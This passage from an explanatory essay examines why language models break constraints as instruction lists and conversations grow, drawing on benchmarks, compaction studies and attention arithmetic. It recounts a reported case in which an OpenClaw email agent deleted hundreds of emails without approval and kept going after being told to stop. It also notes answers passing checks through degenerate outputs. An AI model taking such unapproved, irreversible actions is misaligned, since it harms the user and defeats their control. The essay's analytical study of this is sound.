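Vasileva also compared joint rates with the rates expected if constraints were independent. Models exceeded the prediction for every number of constraints from one to eleven, with the largest excess, 26 percentage points, for prompts with one constraint. A single constraint has nothing to combine with, so this excess can't show that constraints help one another. The prediction apparently used each constraint's average over lists of every length, which is much lower than the rate at which models follow that constraint when it appears alone. Vasileva accepts that the excess is an artefact of the baseline, so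 the comparison provides little evidence for or against independence.

Failures on most pairs of constraints are close to independent, so knowing that a model failed one barely helps predict whether it failed the other in the same answer. But successes and failures still cluster by model, prompt and answer, so multiplying average success rates underestimates how often an answer meets every constraint. The shop would get a more accurate figure by counting its assistant's faultless replies than by calculating it from an average.

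Constraints can interfere with one another even when the correlation between their failures is low. Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate without interference, but the correlation only measures whether two failures tend to occur together. If every added constraint made the model slightly less likely to follow each of the others, and its failures were otherwise random, the correlation would be zero despite the interference. The drop in per-constraint compliance from about 72% to 41% is evidence of this general interference, even though few particular pairs clash.

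### Rules that need a running count

Vasileva's program also awarded partial credit. If a rule requires 50 words, a 48-word answer fails but scores about 96%. For the rule that no word may appear twice, models averaged 78.6% in partial credit but passed only 28.4% of the time. For the rule that the answer must include certain words, the two figures differed by about two points. Vasileva takes a large difference as a sign that a model understands a rule but can't keep following it to the end of the answer.

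As lists grew, pass rates tended to fall fastest for the rules with large differences. The rank correlation between the size of the difference and the speed of the decline was 0.58. Relative to their initial level, pass rates fell twice as fast for rules about text structure, such as the number of sentences or words, as for rules about which words or letters could appear.

Some constraints may be harder to follow because models write one word at a time. A model told to avoid the word "guarantee" only has to choose another word the few times "guarantee" would fit. If it is told not to repeat any word, it has to compare every new word with all the words so far. Each word is another chance to fail, so $p^k$ applies even within this one rule. With a 2.5% chance of a slip at each of fifty words, the chance of a faultless answer is 28%.

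Exact word counts are also difficult because the assistant has to end its last sentence on exactly the right word, and unless it drafts first, it can't go back and remove one. A required phrase or a longer closing line changes the total, so each extra rule makes it harder to hit, even if the assistant is trying just as hard.

But partial credit is weak evidence that a model has understood a rule. A text written without knowledge of the rule against repetition would still contain many different words and score fairly well. The rule against using a particular letter is a clear exception to the pattern. Its difference was among the largest, at 49 points, but models followed it 47% of the time when it was the only rule and 45% of the time in lists of eight or more. Vasileva found that 71% of violations came in the first fifth of the answer, which suggests that models either use the letter early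 or avoid it throughout.

One of Vasileva's examples shows more directly that a model can understand a constraint it fails to meet. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted their words, found one with eleven words instead of ten, and revised it. In its final answer, two of the three pairs that should have matched in length still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing four sentences, then repeating the first three in reverse order.

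Claude's answer is a clear case of failed execution, because the model gave the rule plenty of weight and still miscounted. Llama's answer passed the program's check, but few users would want the text. If more of the failures are like Claude's, intent explains little about them, but a single example can't show how common such failures are.

### Planning, correcting and retrying

Under the Codex test, a failure counts as a sign of latent capability if better prompting can fix it. Vasileva tried three fixes, each on three models.

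Vasileva tested one possible remedy, having the model plan its answer before writing, against a control with the same output token allowance but no request for a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always planned when asked, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 56% of the time. With planning, each added constraint lowered the rate to 95.2% of its previous value, almost the same as the 94.8% without planning. GPT-5.5 fell below a 50% joint rate one constraint sooner when it planned.

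This result counts against the idea that models drop rules because they start writing without organising them. It also counts a little against an intent gap, because working through the rules in a plan should draw attention to each one. It fits execution failures best, since a model with a plan still has to keep count as it writes. A larger token allowance did help DeepSeek, even without a plan.

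The second remedy gave the model its own answer and asked it to check and revise it. The joint rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and did not rise for Claude. These gains fit either a capability gap or an intent gap, since a second pass is both a new prompt and extra computation. Most of the failures remained. Claude did not improve even when asked directly to find its mistakes, which is hard to explain by saying that it had overlooked the rules.

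The third remedy was to generate five answers and count a success if any of them satisfied every constraint. Vasileva tested it on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. If the five attempts had been independent, the joint rate would have risen by 51 to 54 points at the number of constraints most favorable to this remedy. It rose by only 22 to 24 points, about two-fifths as much. The five answers nearly always differed in wording, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

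The models' chance of success therefore varied from prompt to prompt, but not so sharply that they always succeeded on some and always failed on the rest. Bad luck explains some of their failures, and on those prompts they could have complied in at least a weak sense. On many others they failed so regularly that more attempts would have helped little.

A limit on capability would produce that regularity, but so would a consistent bias, because a model that always gives a certain rule too little weight will break it in every attempt. Retries can separate random failures from regular ones, but they can't show whether a model that fails regularly is unable to follow the rule or able to follow it but doesn't. The self-correction result is more informative here. It suggests that the model is unable to follow most of these constraints, at least with the methods Vasileva tried.

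Vasileva concludes that the only way to postpone the collapse is to raise the pass rate for each constraint, which follows almost directly from the arithmetic. Vasileva trained no models, so whether scale or targeted training would raise those rates remains open.

All these results come from one author's preprint, and the constraints, such as avoiding the letter "e", are more like puzzles than business rules. The furniture shop's rules against bullet points and competitors' names resemble the kinds that decayed slowly in Vasileva's test, and "under 150 words" is much easier than "exactly 50". Its assistant's compliance should therefore fall less with a ten-rule prompt than the curve suggests. The test has nothing like the rule against promising a delivery date, because a simple program can't check it.

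The programs also failed some correct answers and passed some bad ones. Vasileva sampled answers that had failed an ordering puzzle and found that about 27% were correct but used a list format the program couldn't read. On a rule requiring blocks of code, 82% of the passes came from empty blocks. Such errors could greatly shift the rates for particular constraints, but they are unlikely to have produced such a regular decline across so many models.

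### Five, eighty or five hundred rules

Other experiments find that models drop more constraints as lists grow, but their estimates of how many a model can handle vary widely. The type of constraint explains much of the variation.

IFScale, introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), gives one of the more generous estimates of how many constraints a model can handle. The model has to write a business report that includes 10 to 500 given words. Of the 20 models tested, from seven providers, the best included 68% of the words when there were 500. Kutomanov's review of the results describes three patterns of decline. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a critical number of words and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined fastest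 at the start. Most errors were omitted words.

A model can follow a rule to include a word by using it once in a long report, and nothing it writes later can break that rule. This is why models can manage a hundred such rules and still struggle with six of Vasileva's. Current models may manage many more than a hundred. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 rerun of the test, reports roughly a tenfold improvement in a year, though this is a company's own test and isn't peer-reviewed.

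Models do worse when the rules are of different kinds. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models with 10 to 160 rules about word counts, required and forbidden words, paragraph counts, and exact openings and closings. By 80 rules, no model produced a faultless answer, whether the rules came as a list, a table or prose. If errors are independent, a model that follows each rule 99% of the time should produce faultless answers 45% of the time at 80 rules, so these models must have been well short of 99%.

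*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) appears to contradict Vasileva, because it attributes the decline to conflicts between rules. Anand and Chattaraj tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on up to 20 rules drawn at random from a pool of 22. All three models followed about 96% of rules when given one at a time. With 20 rules at once, Sonnet followed 60%, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

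Much of this drop comes from rules that cannot be followed together. Anand and Chattaraj deliberately kept impossible combinations, since real prompts may contain them, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs are impossible. For example, one rule sets a maximum of 50 words and another a minimum of 150. When a prompt contains 20 of the 22 rules, both of these appear 82% of the time. Another rule, which requires an answer in JSON, a strict data format, conflicts with nine others. No model could approach a full score on such prompts, so the 60% and the 20% partly reflect which rules each model dropped.

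The possible pairs are more relevant. Anand and Chattaraj say that about 12% of these fail together more often than the separate pass rates predict, but their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% excludes that estimate. Their examples are more useful than the percentage. Models never combined exactly five bullet points with a section headed "Assumptions", possibly because they wrote the assumptions as further bullet points. As in Vasileva's finding about sentence counts, the linked rules concern the same feature of the text. Vasileva's screening removed many of the worst clashes in advance, which helps explain the low correlations.

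Anand and Chattaraj also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list of rules once, grouping related rules, merging duplicates and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 rules, the rewrite raised the share of rules that GPT-5-mini followed by 11 percentage points and the share that Gemini followed by 3.3, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet. GPT-5-mini's gain counts as latent capability under the Codex test, because the model did better when the same demands were better organized. But even with the rewritten list, it broke about two-thirds of the rules when the list was longest.

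Kutomanov tried to remove differences between rules. Each rule in his test tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so all the rules are equally hard and none affects the rest. He estimated how many rules a model can be given and still make 95% of the replacements correctly, and called this number its instruction capacity. For GPT-4o mini, the only model he measured, it was 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, it fell to 18 or 19. So even with rules this simple, capacity depends on how much of the text the model has to change.

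### The comparison with human memory

Vasileva says that models stop performing reliably at five or six constraints, and notes that this is close to estimates of human working memory. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind, and Nelson Cowan later reduced the estimate to about four. Vasileva suggests the similarity may reflect a general limit on keeping track of several things at once, but does not claim that people and models share a mechanism.

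The resemblance comes mostly from how the limit was measured. The figure of five or six applies only to the best models in the test, since most fell below a 50% joint rate at two or three constraints. It also depends on the 50% standard, and Vasileva estimates that most models would manage one or two constraints at 90%. A fixed number of places in memory should not vary much with the material, but the limit is about 37 for Kutomanov's word replacements and in the hundreds for IFScale's keywords.

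Independent errors can produce a number near seven without any memory limit. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, its chance of following all of them falls below 50% at seven rules. At 95% per rule, this happens at fourteen rules, and at 99%, at sixty-nine. The human figures also measure how many items people can recall after the experimenter takes them away, whereas a model's rules stay in its context, word for word, while it writes. Kutomanov notes that Miller himself regarded the number seven as more or less a coincidence.

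A test designed to measure working memory provides better evidence. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the n-back task, where the subject sees a series of items and says whether each matches the one $n$ places earlier. The model had a limit very similar to the human one, and rewording the instructions did not remove it. In a later study, Gong and Zhang trained small models on the task and linked the limit to attention that spread out more widely as $n$ grew. This supports the idea that tracking draws on a limited capacity in these systems, although GPT-3.5 is several generations old and matching items is very different from writing a customer a reply.

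The shape of the decline is also more informative than any particular number. If a model could hold only a fixed number of rules, it should follow nearly all of them up to that limit and only then begin to drop them. The average in Vasileva's test instead falls from the start, which suggests that each added rule makes the others harder to follow. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady on IFScale before their scores fell, and Claude Opus 4.7 followed about as many of Vasileva's constraints when given six at a time as when given one at a time. Some models may therefore have something like a capacity, though its size would depend on the rules.

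## Why models lose instructions in long contexts

In a long conversation, an assistant can fail to follow even a single rule. Forty messages after the shop's system prompt, the rule about delivery dates may be absent because the software that runs the assistant has cut off or summarised the early part of the conversation. The rule may still be present, but if the model doesn't retrieve it, it has no effect on the computation behind the reply. Or the model may retrieve the rule, but the customer's wish for a date may outweigh it. People call all three failures forgetting, and in each case the customer gets the same promise of a Friday delivery.

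A rule that is absent or unretrieved points to a capability gap, and one that is outweighed points to an intent gap.

### Rules that are no longer there

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the system has to drop or condense part of it. The crudest method is a sliding window, which drops the oldest messages as new ones arrive. Agents that work for hours usually rely on compaction instead, in which a language model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces it. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (the current coding agent, not the 2021 model) among the products that do this.

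*RECAP* (2026) gives the text of one such summary request, which tells the model to write a concise handoff note for another agent, covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. The software then keeps the original task prompt, the new summary and the agent's most recent step, and deletes everything else. A rule in the task prompt therefore survives word for word, but a rule the user adds later survives only if the summary includes it.

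*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. The agent could often recover what it needed for the task by rereading its files, but many of the users' rules existed only in the conversation. On a separate set of benchmark tasks, the losses grew with the number of compactions. Task scores barely changed, so a benchmark that checks only the finished program would not detect them. The shop's rule against promising a delivery date resembles the instructions that were dropped more often, because it restricts how the assistant does its job.

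A deleted rule creates a capability gap for the model that writes the next reply, since a larger model would be no better at following a rule it can't see. But the summariser had the rule in its context, and *RECAP*'s request explicitly mentions constraints. A sixfold difference suggests that summarisers give prohibitions too little weight, which would be an intent gap at the summarising step. That interpretation would be wrong if the lost rules were just harder to notice, for example because users mention them once in passing but repeatedly discuss what they want built. Comparing rules that users had stated equally often would help to settle which explanation is right.

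Either way, safety constraints can be pinned so that compaction can't rewrite them, which requires neither scale nor training. *Governance Decay* (2026), which studies how agents lose these constraints, proposes this remedy and attributes the loss to deletion during compaction. It contrasts this explanation with that of Gamage, who also found that models broke prohibitions more often as conversations grew longer, but attributed this to weakening attention. Both could be right about different systems. Running the same conversation with and without compaction would show which explanation applies, since a rule that fails only after compaction has probably been deleted.

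A summary can also add instructions that nobody gave. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to reply to a friend with the film titles the friend had requested. The summariser records the next step as sending the list of films, and the agent sends every title it has found, including ones the friend didn't ask for. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish the summariser's plan from an established fact.

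### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described what may be a real case in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent removed hundreds of emails without approval and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut it down. Yue said the large inbox had triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

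The story rests on Yue's posts and screenshots, and TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. Her diagnosis is plausible but leaves some things unexplained. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her telling a commenter that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. If she did, the leftover instruction may have outweighed her request to wait. Losing an old instruction to compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she sent new messages telling it to stop, unless they reached the model too late.

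When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer whether or not it had lost the instruction earlier. It then saved the rule to a memory file, which survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. A record of what was in the agent's context when the deletions began would be better evidence of whether the instruction had been lost.

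### The arithmetic of attention

If a rule is still in the context, a common explanation for its failure is attention dilution. Attention gives each earlier token a score $s_i$, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a single token carries the shop's rule, and its score is higher by $d$ than the scores of $n$ other tokens, which are all equal. Its share of the attention is

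$$w = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + n}$$

The rule's token gets half the attention when $e^d = n$, so its lead $d$ must be $\ln n$, which is about 6.9 for a thousand competing tokens and 13.8 for a million. If the lead stays at 6.9 as the context grows, the token's share falls from 50% at a thousand competitors to 9% at ten thousand, 1% at a hundred thousand and 0.1% at a million.

This looks like a capability gap, because the rule loses influence even though the model gives it the same score as before. But the calculation overstates the problem. Most tokens in a long conversation are irrelevant to the next word, and a token that scores 5 lower than another gets less than a hundredth of its weight. A model also performs many attention computations, in parallel and in successive layers, and one of them may give the rule a large weight even if the others don't. There is also no threshold at 50% where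 the model's behavior suddenly changes.

An apparent limit on attention may instead reflect what training rewarded. Training sets the parameters that determine attention scores, so the model learns how large a lead to give an instruction's score over the scores of other text. The required lead grows slowly, increasing by only 2.3 when there is ten times as much text. But if the developer rarely rewarded the model for following a rule from forty messages ago, training did little to teach it a larger lead.

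This objection is correct, but it doesn't make every attention failure an intent gap, because a model learns all its abilities, including arithmetic. The distinction depends on whether light fine-tuning can change the scores. If even extensive training can't change them, the model may have a real limit. For example, if a model's parameters could not produce a lead above 10, it could not give the rule half its attention against more than about 22,000 equal competitors, whatever its training rewarded.

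In Gong and Zhang's small models, attention spread out as the n-back memory task grew harder. According to Kutomanov, these models learned the task from scratch. They were not trained to please users or to do any other task, so it is hard to attribute the spread to a reward for something else. This favours a capability gap, at least in small models. That conclusion would be weaker if longer training or a modest increase in size kept the attention concentrated.

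### Finding a fact and applying a rule

Early tests of long contexts measured whether a model could find a fact in a long text. Kutomanov recounts that Liu and colleagues found models used information best when it was at the start or end of their input and worst when it was in the middle. In RULER, a later benchmark, only about half of 17 models still performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens, although their developers claimed that all of them could handle at least that much. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

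Newer models are much better at recalling facts from long contexts. Eliav generated a fictional universe of 8,780 uniquely named star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have learned its facts in training. The models' recall stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. Near their limits, the models increasingly refused to answer, and they never invented answers to the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the context.

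These same models never produced a faultless answer when Eliav gave them 80 rules, so their difficulty with the rules probably had little to do with finding text. A current assistant that breaks the shop's rule after a few thousand tokens could probably still quote it if asked.

A model that can quote a rule on request may still fail to recall it when it is needed. A question about a fictional guild names the guild, which gives the model something to match, but the question "Where is my sofa?" shares no words with the rule "never promise a delivery date". NoLiMa, another benchmark that Kutomanov describes, removed such shared wording, so models had to find the relevant passage by its meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models fell below half their accuracy on short inputs, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The models are old, but the distinction still matters. Eliav's results are good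 evidence that current models can retrieve a rule when someone asks for it, but weaker evidence that they retrieve it unprompted.

*Slipstream* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, even though all the relevant information remained present. Deletion therefore can't have caused the drop, but either of the other kinds of forgetting could have. If the models could recite the relevant information and still failed, the problem would lie in how they used it.

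### Repeating the rule

The simplest way to test whether a rule has lost its influence is to repeat it. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used 71 conversations about images, each up to 20 turns long. Between questions, the user introduced up to six lasting requirements, such as starting every sentence with the letter S or using no more than four sentences. A program checked whether the responses met each requirement. Compliance averaged 81% at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth, but the number of requirements also grew, so the drop combines the effect of having more requirements with the effect of their being further back in the conversation.

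Epstein and colleagues then repeated all the requirements at the end of the input while leaving the originals in place. They report an average gain of 22.3 percentage points, though their figures for the three individual models average 22.6. The gains were similar in size, but they removed very different shares of the models' failures:

| Model | Requirements followed | With repetition at the end | Share of failures removed |
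|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% | 89% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed nearly all the requirements once they were close by, so it could evidently understand and carry them out. Gemini 1.5 Pro still broke a quarter of the requirements when they were close by, so about half of its failures came from something other than distance, such as execution or the number of requirements. People who wrote reference answers followed 94% of the requirements but took about ten minutes per answer.

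Epstein and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was retrieving the requirements. That is a reasonable reading, but the repetition also gathered scattered requirements into one place and may have led the models to give them more weight. Emphasising the requirements in their original places would separate these two effects. All three models date from 2024, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current models.

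Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found a similar loss in short prompts. Most contained a few hundred tokens, and the longest averaged about 900. Mittal took prompts from IFEval, each with a formatting constraint, and added a second task, such as a trivia question, arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. Adding five arithmetic problems reduced compliance from 86.1% to 66.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini, from 89.3% to 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 88.9% to 70.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Putting the constraint under a heading marked important and ending the prompt with a reminder to follow it brought compliance to between 90% and 100% in every condition.

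The constraint stayed visible throughout, so Mittal argues that the models did not fail to retrieve it in the usual sense. The suggested cause is that the demanding task dominates the model's internal state, which leaves the constraint with less effect on each new word. Mittal recommends rewarding models during training for following constraints while they do demanding tasks, a remedy that fits an intent gap.

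However, the two prompts differed in more than the reminder. In the first, the model had to complete the original IFEval task, often an essay, as well as the added problem. In the second, Mittal kept the added problem but only the formatting constraint from the IFEval task. When the added problem was a trivia question, this cut the average answer from 558 tokens to 248. The model had less to do, which may be one reason it often did better with the reminder than on the original prompt with no added task.

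The first prompt may also have been ambiguous. Compliance fell most for constraints on the end or overall structure of the answer, by up to 50 percentage points, and hardly fell for bans on particular words or commas. Mittal compares this with human memory, since people are more likely to forget an action they have to perform later than a prohibition they apply continuously. But suppose a user asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase, then adds a trivia question. A model that ends the essay correctly and answers the question below it fails the check, although it did roughly what the user asked. The same confusion could arise with the number of bullet points or a required format, but much less easily with a forbidden word.

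Another of Mittal's experiments, which combined several constraints, isolates the reminder's effect better because it compares matched prompts with and without it. The reminder raised compliance by an average of only 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, and in some conditions it reduced compliance. With one constraint and one arithmetic problem, o4-mini and Llama complied every time with or without the reminder. Each condition had only ten prompts, but these results suggest that the reminder did not cause most of the recovery in the main experiment.

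The reminder was also generic, telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above without restating them, whereas Epstein and colleagues repeated the actual requirements. Mittal suggests naming each rule in the reminder, which would show whether the content of the repetition matters. If naming the rules made no difference, distance would be an unlikely explanation for failures in such short prompts.

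### Fifty turns

Researchers sometimes use the term "instruction drift" for a gradual loss of compliance over a conversation. It can begin within a few turns. In Multi-IF, a benchmark that Kutomanov describes, the user adds one requirement in the second turn and another in the third. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.877 on the first turn and 0.707 on the third. The models increasingly broke requirements they had met a turn or two earlier, so they had already shown that they could understand and follow them.

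In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) followed drift much further, over simulated conversations of 50 turns. They took constraints from real conversations, such as avoiding pronouns or making every response snarky, and used a judge model to check whether each reply satisfied every constraint in force at that point. They tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

With a single constraint from the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The paper's headline figure, a fall of more than 11%, seems to be for Gemini, the best model. With three constraints from the start, the average fall was 38%. When the user introduced the constraints one by one, it was 63%, partly because there were three constraints by the end instead of one. In a separate check, the judge wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant answers. Such errors would lower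 the scores throughout but would not by themselves cause a decline.

Some of these losses may have occurred because the instructions were deleted. Canaverde and colleagues used a sliding window that dropped earlier text whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context. They point to a version of the test in which the user keeps adding and replacing constraints, so that every active constraint dates from the last 15 turns. Accuracy still fell by 27% on average, and by 9% for Gemini. Deletion does not explain this drop, although the accumulation of constraints may explain some of it.

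Each time the user replaced the old constraint instead of adding another, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The models could therefore still understand and follow a new rule after forty turns of conversation. Simple dilution doesn't predict this, because a new rule at turn 41 has just as many tokens competing with it as an old one. Accuracy seems to depend on how long ago the rule appeared, or on what has happened since.

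After each replacement, accuracy also fell faster than it had after the first turn. Interference from the old rules might explain this. In an experiment that Kutomanov describes, Wang and Sun gave models a stream of updates to labelled values and asked for the latest value of each. With the input length held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two labels to under 5% with 46. This favours a capability gap, because the models could not keep current values separate from the old ones. That interpretation would no longer hold if light fine-tuning on a different kind of update solved the problem.

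Distance also doesn't explain why models were less accurate after receiving three constraints one by one than after receiving all three at the start. The number of constraints was the same, and the later ones were more recent when they arrived separately. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble retaining earlier constraints or working out how the constraints fitted together. A model might also mistake an added constraint for a replacement.

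The model may also be imitating its own earlier replies. When all three constraints apply from the start, the earlier replies are at least attempts to satisfy them. When the third is added late, many of the earlier replies break it, and a model that continues their pattern will tend to break it too, much as the original Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. Such imitation would be an intent gap. To test for it, researchers could rewrite the earlier replies to satisfy the new constraint and leave everything else unchanged. If accuracy stayed low, imitation would not be the cause.

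### Encoded but unused

Adding reminders or rewriting replies changes the text, so neither can show directly how the model was processing the original. Two techniques from research on models' internals leave the text unchanged.

One method is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular piece of information from the numbers inside a model. Researchers could run many long conversations with and without the rule about delivery dates, then train a probe to tell them apart using the model's internal numbers just before the assistant answers the question about the sofa. If the probe succeeds in cases where the assistant promises Friday, the model has encoded something about the rule but not acted on it. This would be evidence against the idea that information about the rule was missing from the model's computation. It would not establish an intent gap, because the probe might detect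 a signal too weak or too mixed with other information for the rest of the model to use.

The other technique, attention steering, changes the attention scores directly. Adding $c$ to the score of every token in the rule multiplies the rule's weight relative to the rest of the context by $e^c$. In the earlier calculation, a lead of 6.9 left the rule with 1% of the attention among a hundred thousand competitors. Adding 4.6 would restore its share to half. If the assistant then withheld the date, that would show it could follow the rule forty messages in, without a reminder or any other change to the text. This kind of evidence, called model surgery, counts under the Codex test.

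But an experimenter who strengthens only the rule about delivery dates has done part of the assistant's work, because recognising which of ten rules applies to a question about a sofa is part of following them. A fairer test would be to strengthen the whole system prompt by the same amount in every conversation. If the assistant then kept its rules and could still follow the conversation, training had probably given the system prompt too little weight. If it kept them only when the experimenter singled out the relevant rule, it probably had trouble recognising when that rule applied, which is a capability gap.

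## Whether scale removes the failures

People use "scale" to mean more parameters, a longer context, more computation per reply, or a later release in which the developer has changed many things at once. These changes have had very different effects on instruction following.

### More parameters

The effect of size alone is easiest to see in models from the same release, which have had much the same training. Vasileva tested Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The larger model, with nearly six times as many parameters, satisfied every constraint in 12.4% of its answers, compared with 11.6% for the smaller one.

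The larger Llama model followed 62.4% of constraints given one at a time, against 56.2% for the smaller model, but its advantage nearly disappeared with twelve at once, when the figures were 37.3% and 36.3%. This fits poorly with the simplest capability explanation, that larger models can keep track of more requirements. The extra parameters seem to have helped with individual constraints but not with combining them.

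Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, found a larger effect of scale among smaller models. In each benchmark conversation, the user states one to three checkable constraints along the way, and the model's last reply must satisfy all of them. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the open model Qwen3.5 passed 14.8% of these tasks with 4 billion parameters, 16.0% with 9 billion and 22.2% with 27 billion.

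Size also seems to matter in customer support. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models 600 queries and the rules for five kinds of support agent, covering matters such as tone, format and permitted subjects. GPT-5 broke the rules 660 times, GPT-5 mini 700 times and GPT-5 nano 848 times. But even GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three, broke fewer than the older GPT-4o, which had 1,121 violations. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested and came third, so the comparisons among OpenAI's models are more trustworthy than the overall ranking.

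*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that larger models cope better with long lists of constraints. Its benchmark asks for a document with separate constraints on each section, such as writing one section in German. The researchers kept the number of constraints on a section fixed and added more to the other sections. Each increase lowered GPT-5 nano's score on a section by 5.5% on average, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3, a leading open model. A capability gap would produce this pattern. However, GPT-5 nano belongs to an earlier generation than GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3 comes from another developer, so the models differ in more than size.

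Training may give a smaller model some of the benefits of scale. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, report that a model with 4 billion parameters scored 73.4% on complex instructions after training on 1,000 expert examples. A Qwen3 model about 60 times as large scored 73.9% without that training.

Vasileva concludes that scale does not predict how well a model combines constraints. The Llama pair supports this, but Vasileva's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked second on single constraints and eleventh overall by per-constraint rate. It often left out answer markers, which probably explains much of the drop. These comparisons show that a larger model usually does modestly better under a given training recipe, but they can't exclude the possibility that larger models gain more from better post-training.

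### A longer context window

A longer context window helps when a conversation would overflow a shorter one. The shop's rules would stay in the window word for word, even in conversations that the software now has to cut or summarise. Some of the models that Canaverde and colleagues tested over 50 turns would have kept the oldest text, which their software dropped.

A longer context window would not fix the failures in Vasileva's test, where the whole prompt is a few sentences long. It would not have helped in ComplexIF either, where the conversations already fit easily. Xu and colleagues found no trend in compliance between conversations of four turns and conversations of ten, and models satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those from the last one.

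A longer context window may even make matters worse, because people and agents tend to fill the space they have. A rule then competes with more text, and the extra room does not make the model give the rule more weight.

### More computation on each answer

Many current models can write out a line of reasoning before they answer. Developers call this thinking, and it lets a model do more computation on a request without adding parameters.

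In ComplexIF, thinking before answering helped more than size did. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6% and the 9B version's from 16.0% to 28.0%, so the smaller model with thinking beat the larger one without it. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, passed 12.7% of tasks at low reasoning effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high.

Thinking lengthened Qwen3.5's average response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100, but it removed only a fifth of the 27-billion-parameter version's failures. In the customer support test, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations by only about 9%, from 1,202 to 1,094.

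Each increase in effort can also add less than the one before. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data rather than on instruction following specifically, raising Claude Opus 5.5's effort setting from low to medium added 17.0 points, but the next two steps up added only 5.9 and 4.0. This doesn't hold for every model, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 still gained 11.5 points at the last step.

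Xu and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before it answers. That sounds right, even though asking models to plan first made no difference in Vasileva's test. Without the request, the models had the same token allowance and may have used it to reason about the constraints anyway.

The results depended heavily on the token limit. Vasileva limited most models to 4,096 tokens per response, and a model that uses them all on reasoning never finishes its answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth of 15 with that limit and second with a limit of 16,384. DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint rate first fell below 50% at three constraints in the main test, but at five with a larger limit.

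The published results use 16,384 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4,096 for the other 14 models, so Opus 4.7's joint rate of 49.6% is not comparable with theirs. If its earlier tenth place was also by joint rate, it must have scored between 12.6% and 15.0%, the rates of the models that would have ranked just below and above it.

Much of this improvement probably comes from answers that the limit no longer cuts off. Models tend to reason at greater length when they have more constraints to follow, so a tight limit does the most harm on the longest lists. This may be partly why DeepSeek's per-constraint rate fell so steeply in the main test, from 80.8% with one constraint to 12.1% with eight. Such a decline looks like a model losing track of its instructions, but an operator could partly reverse it by raising the limit.

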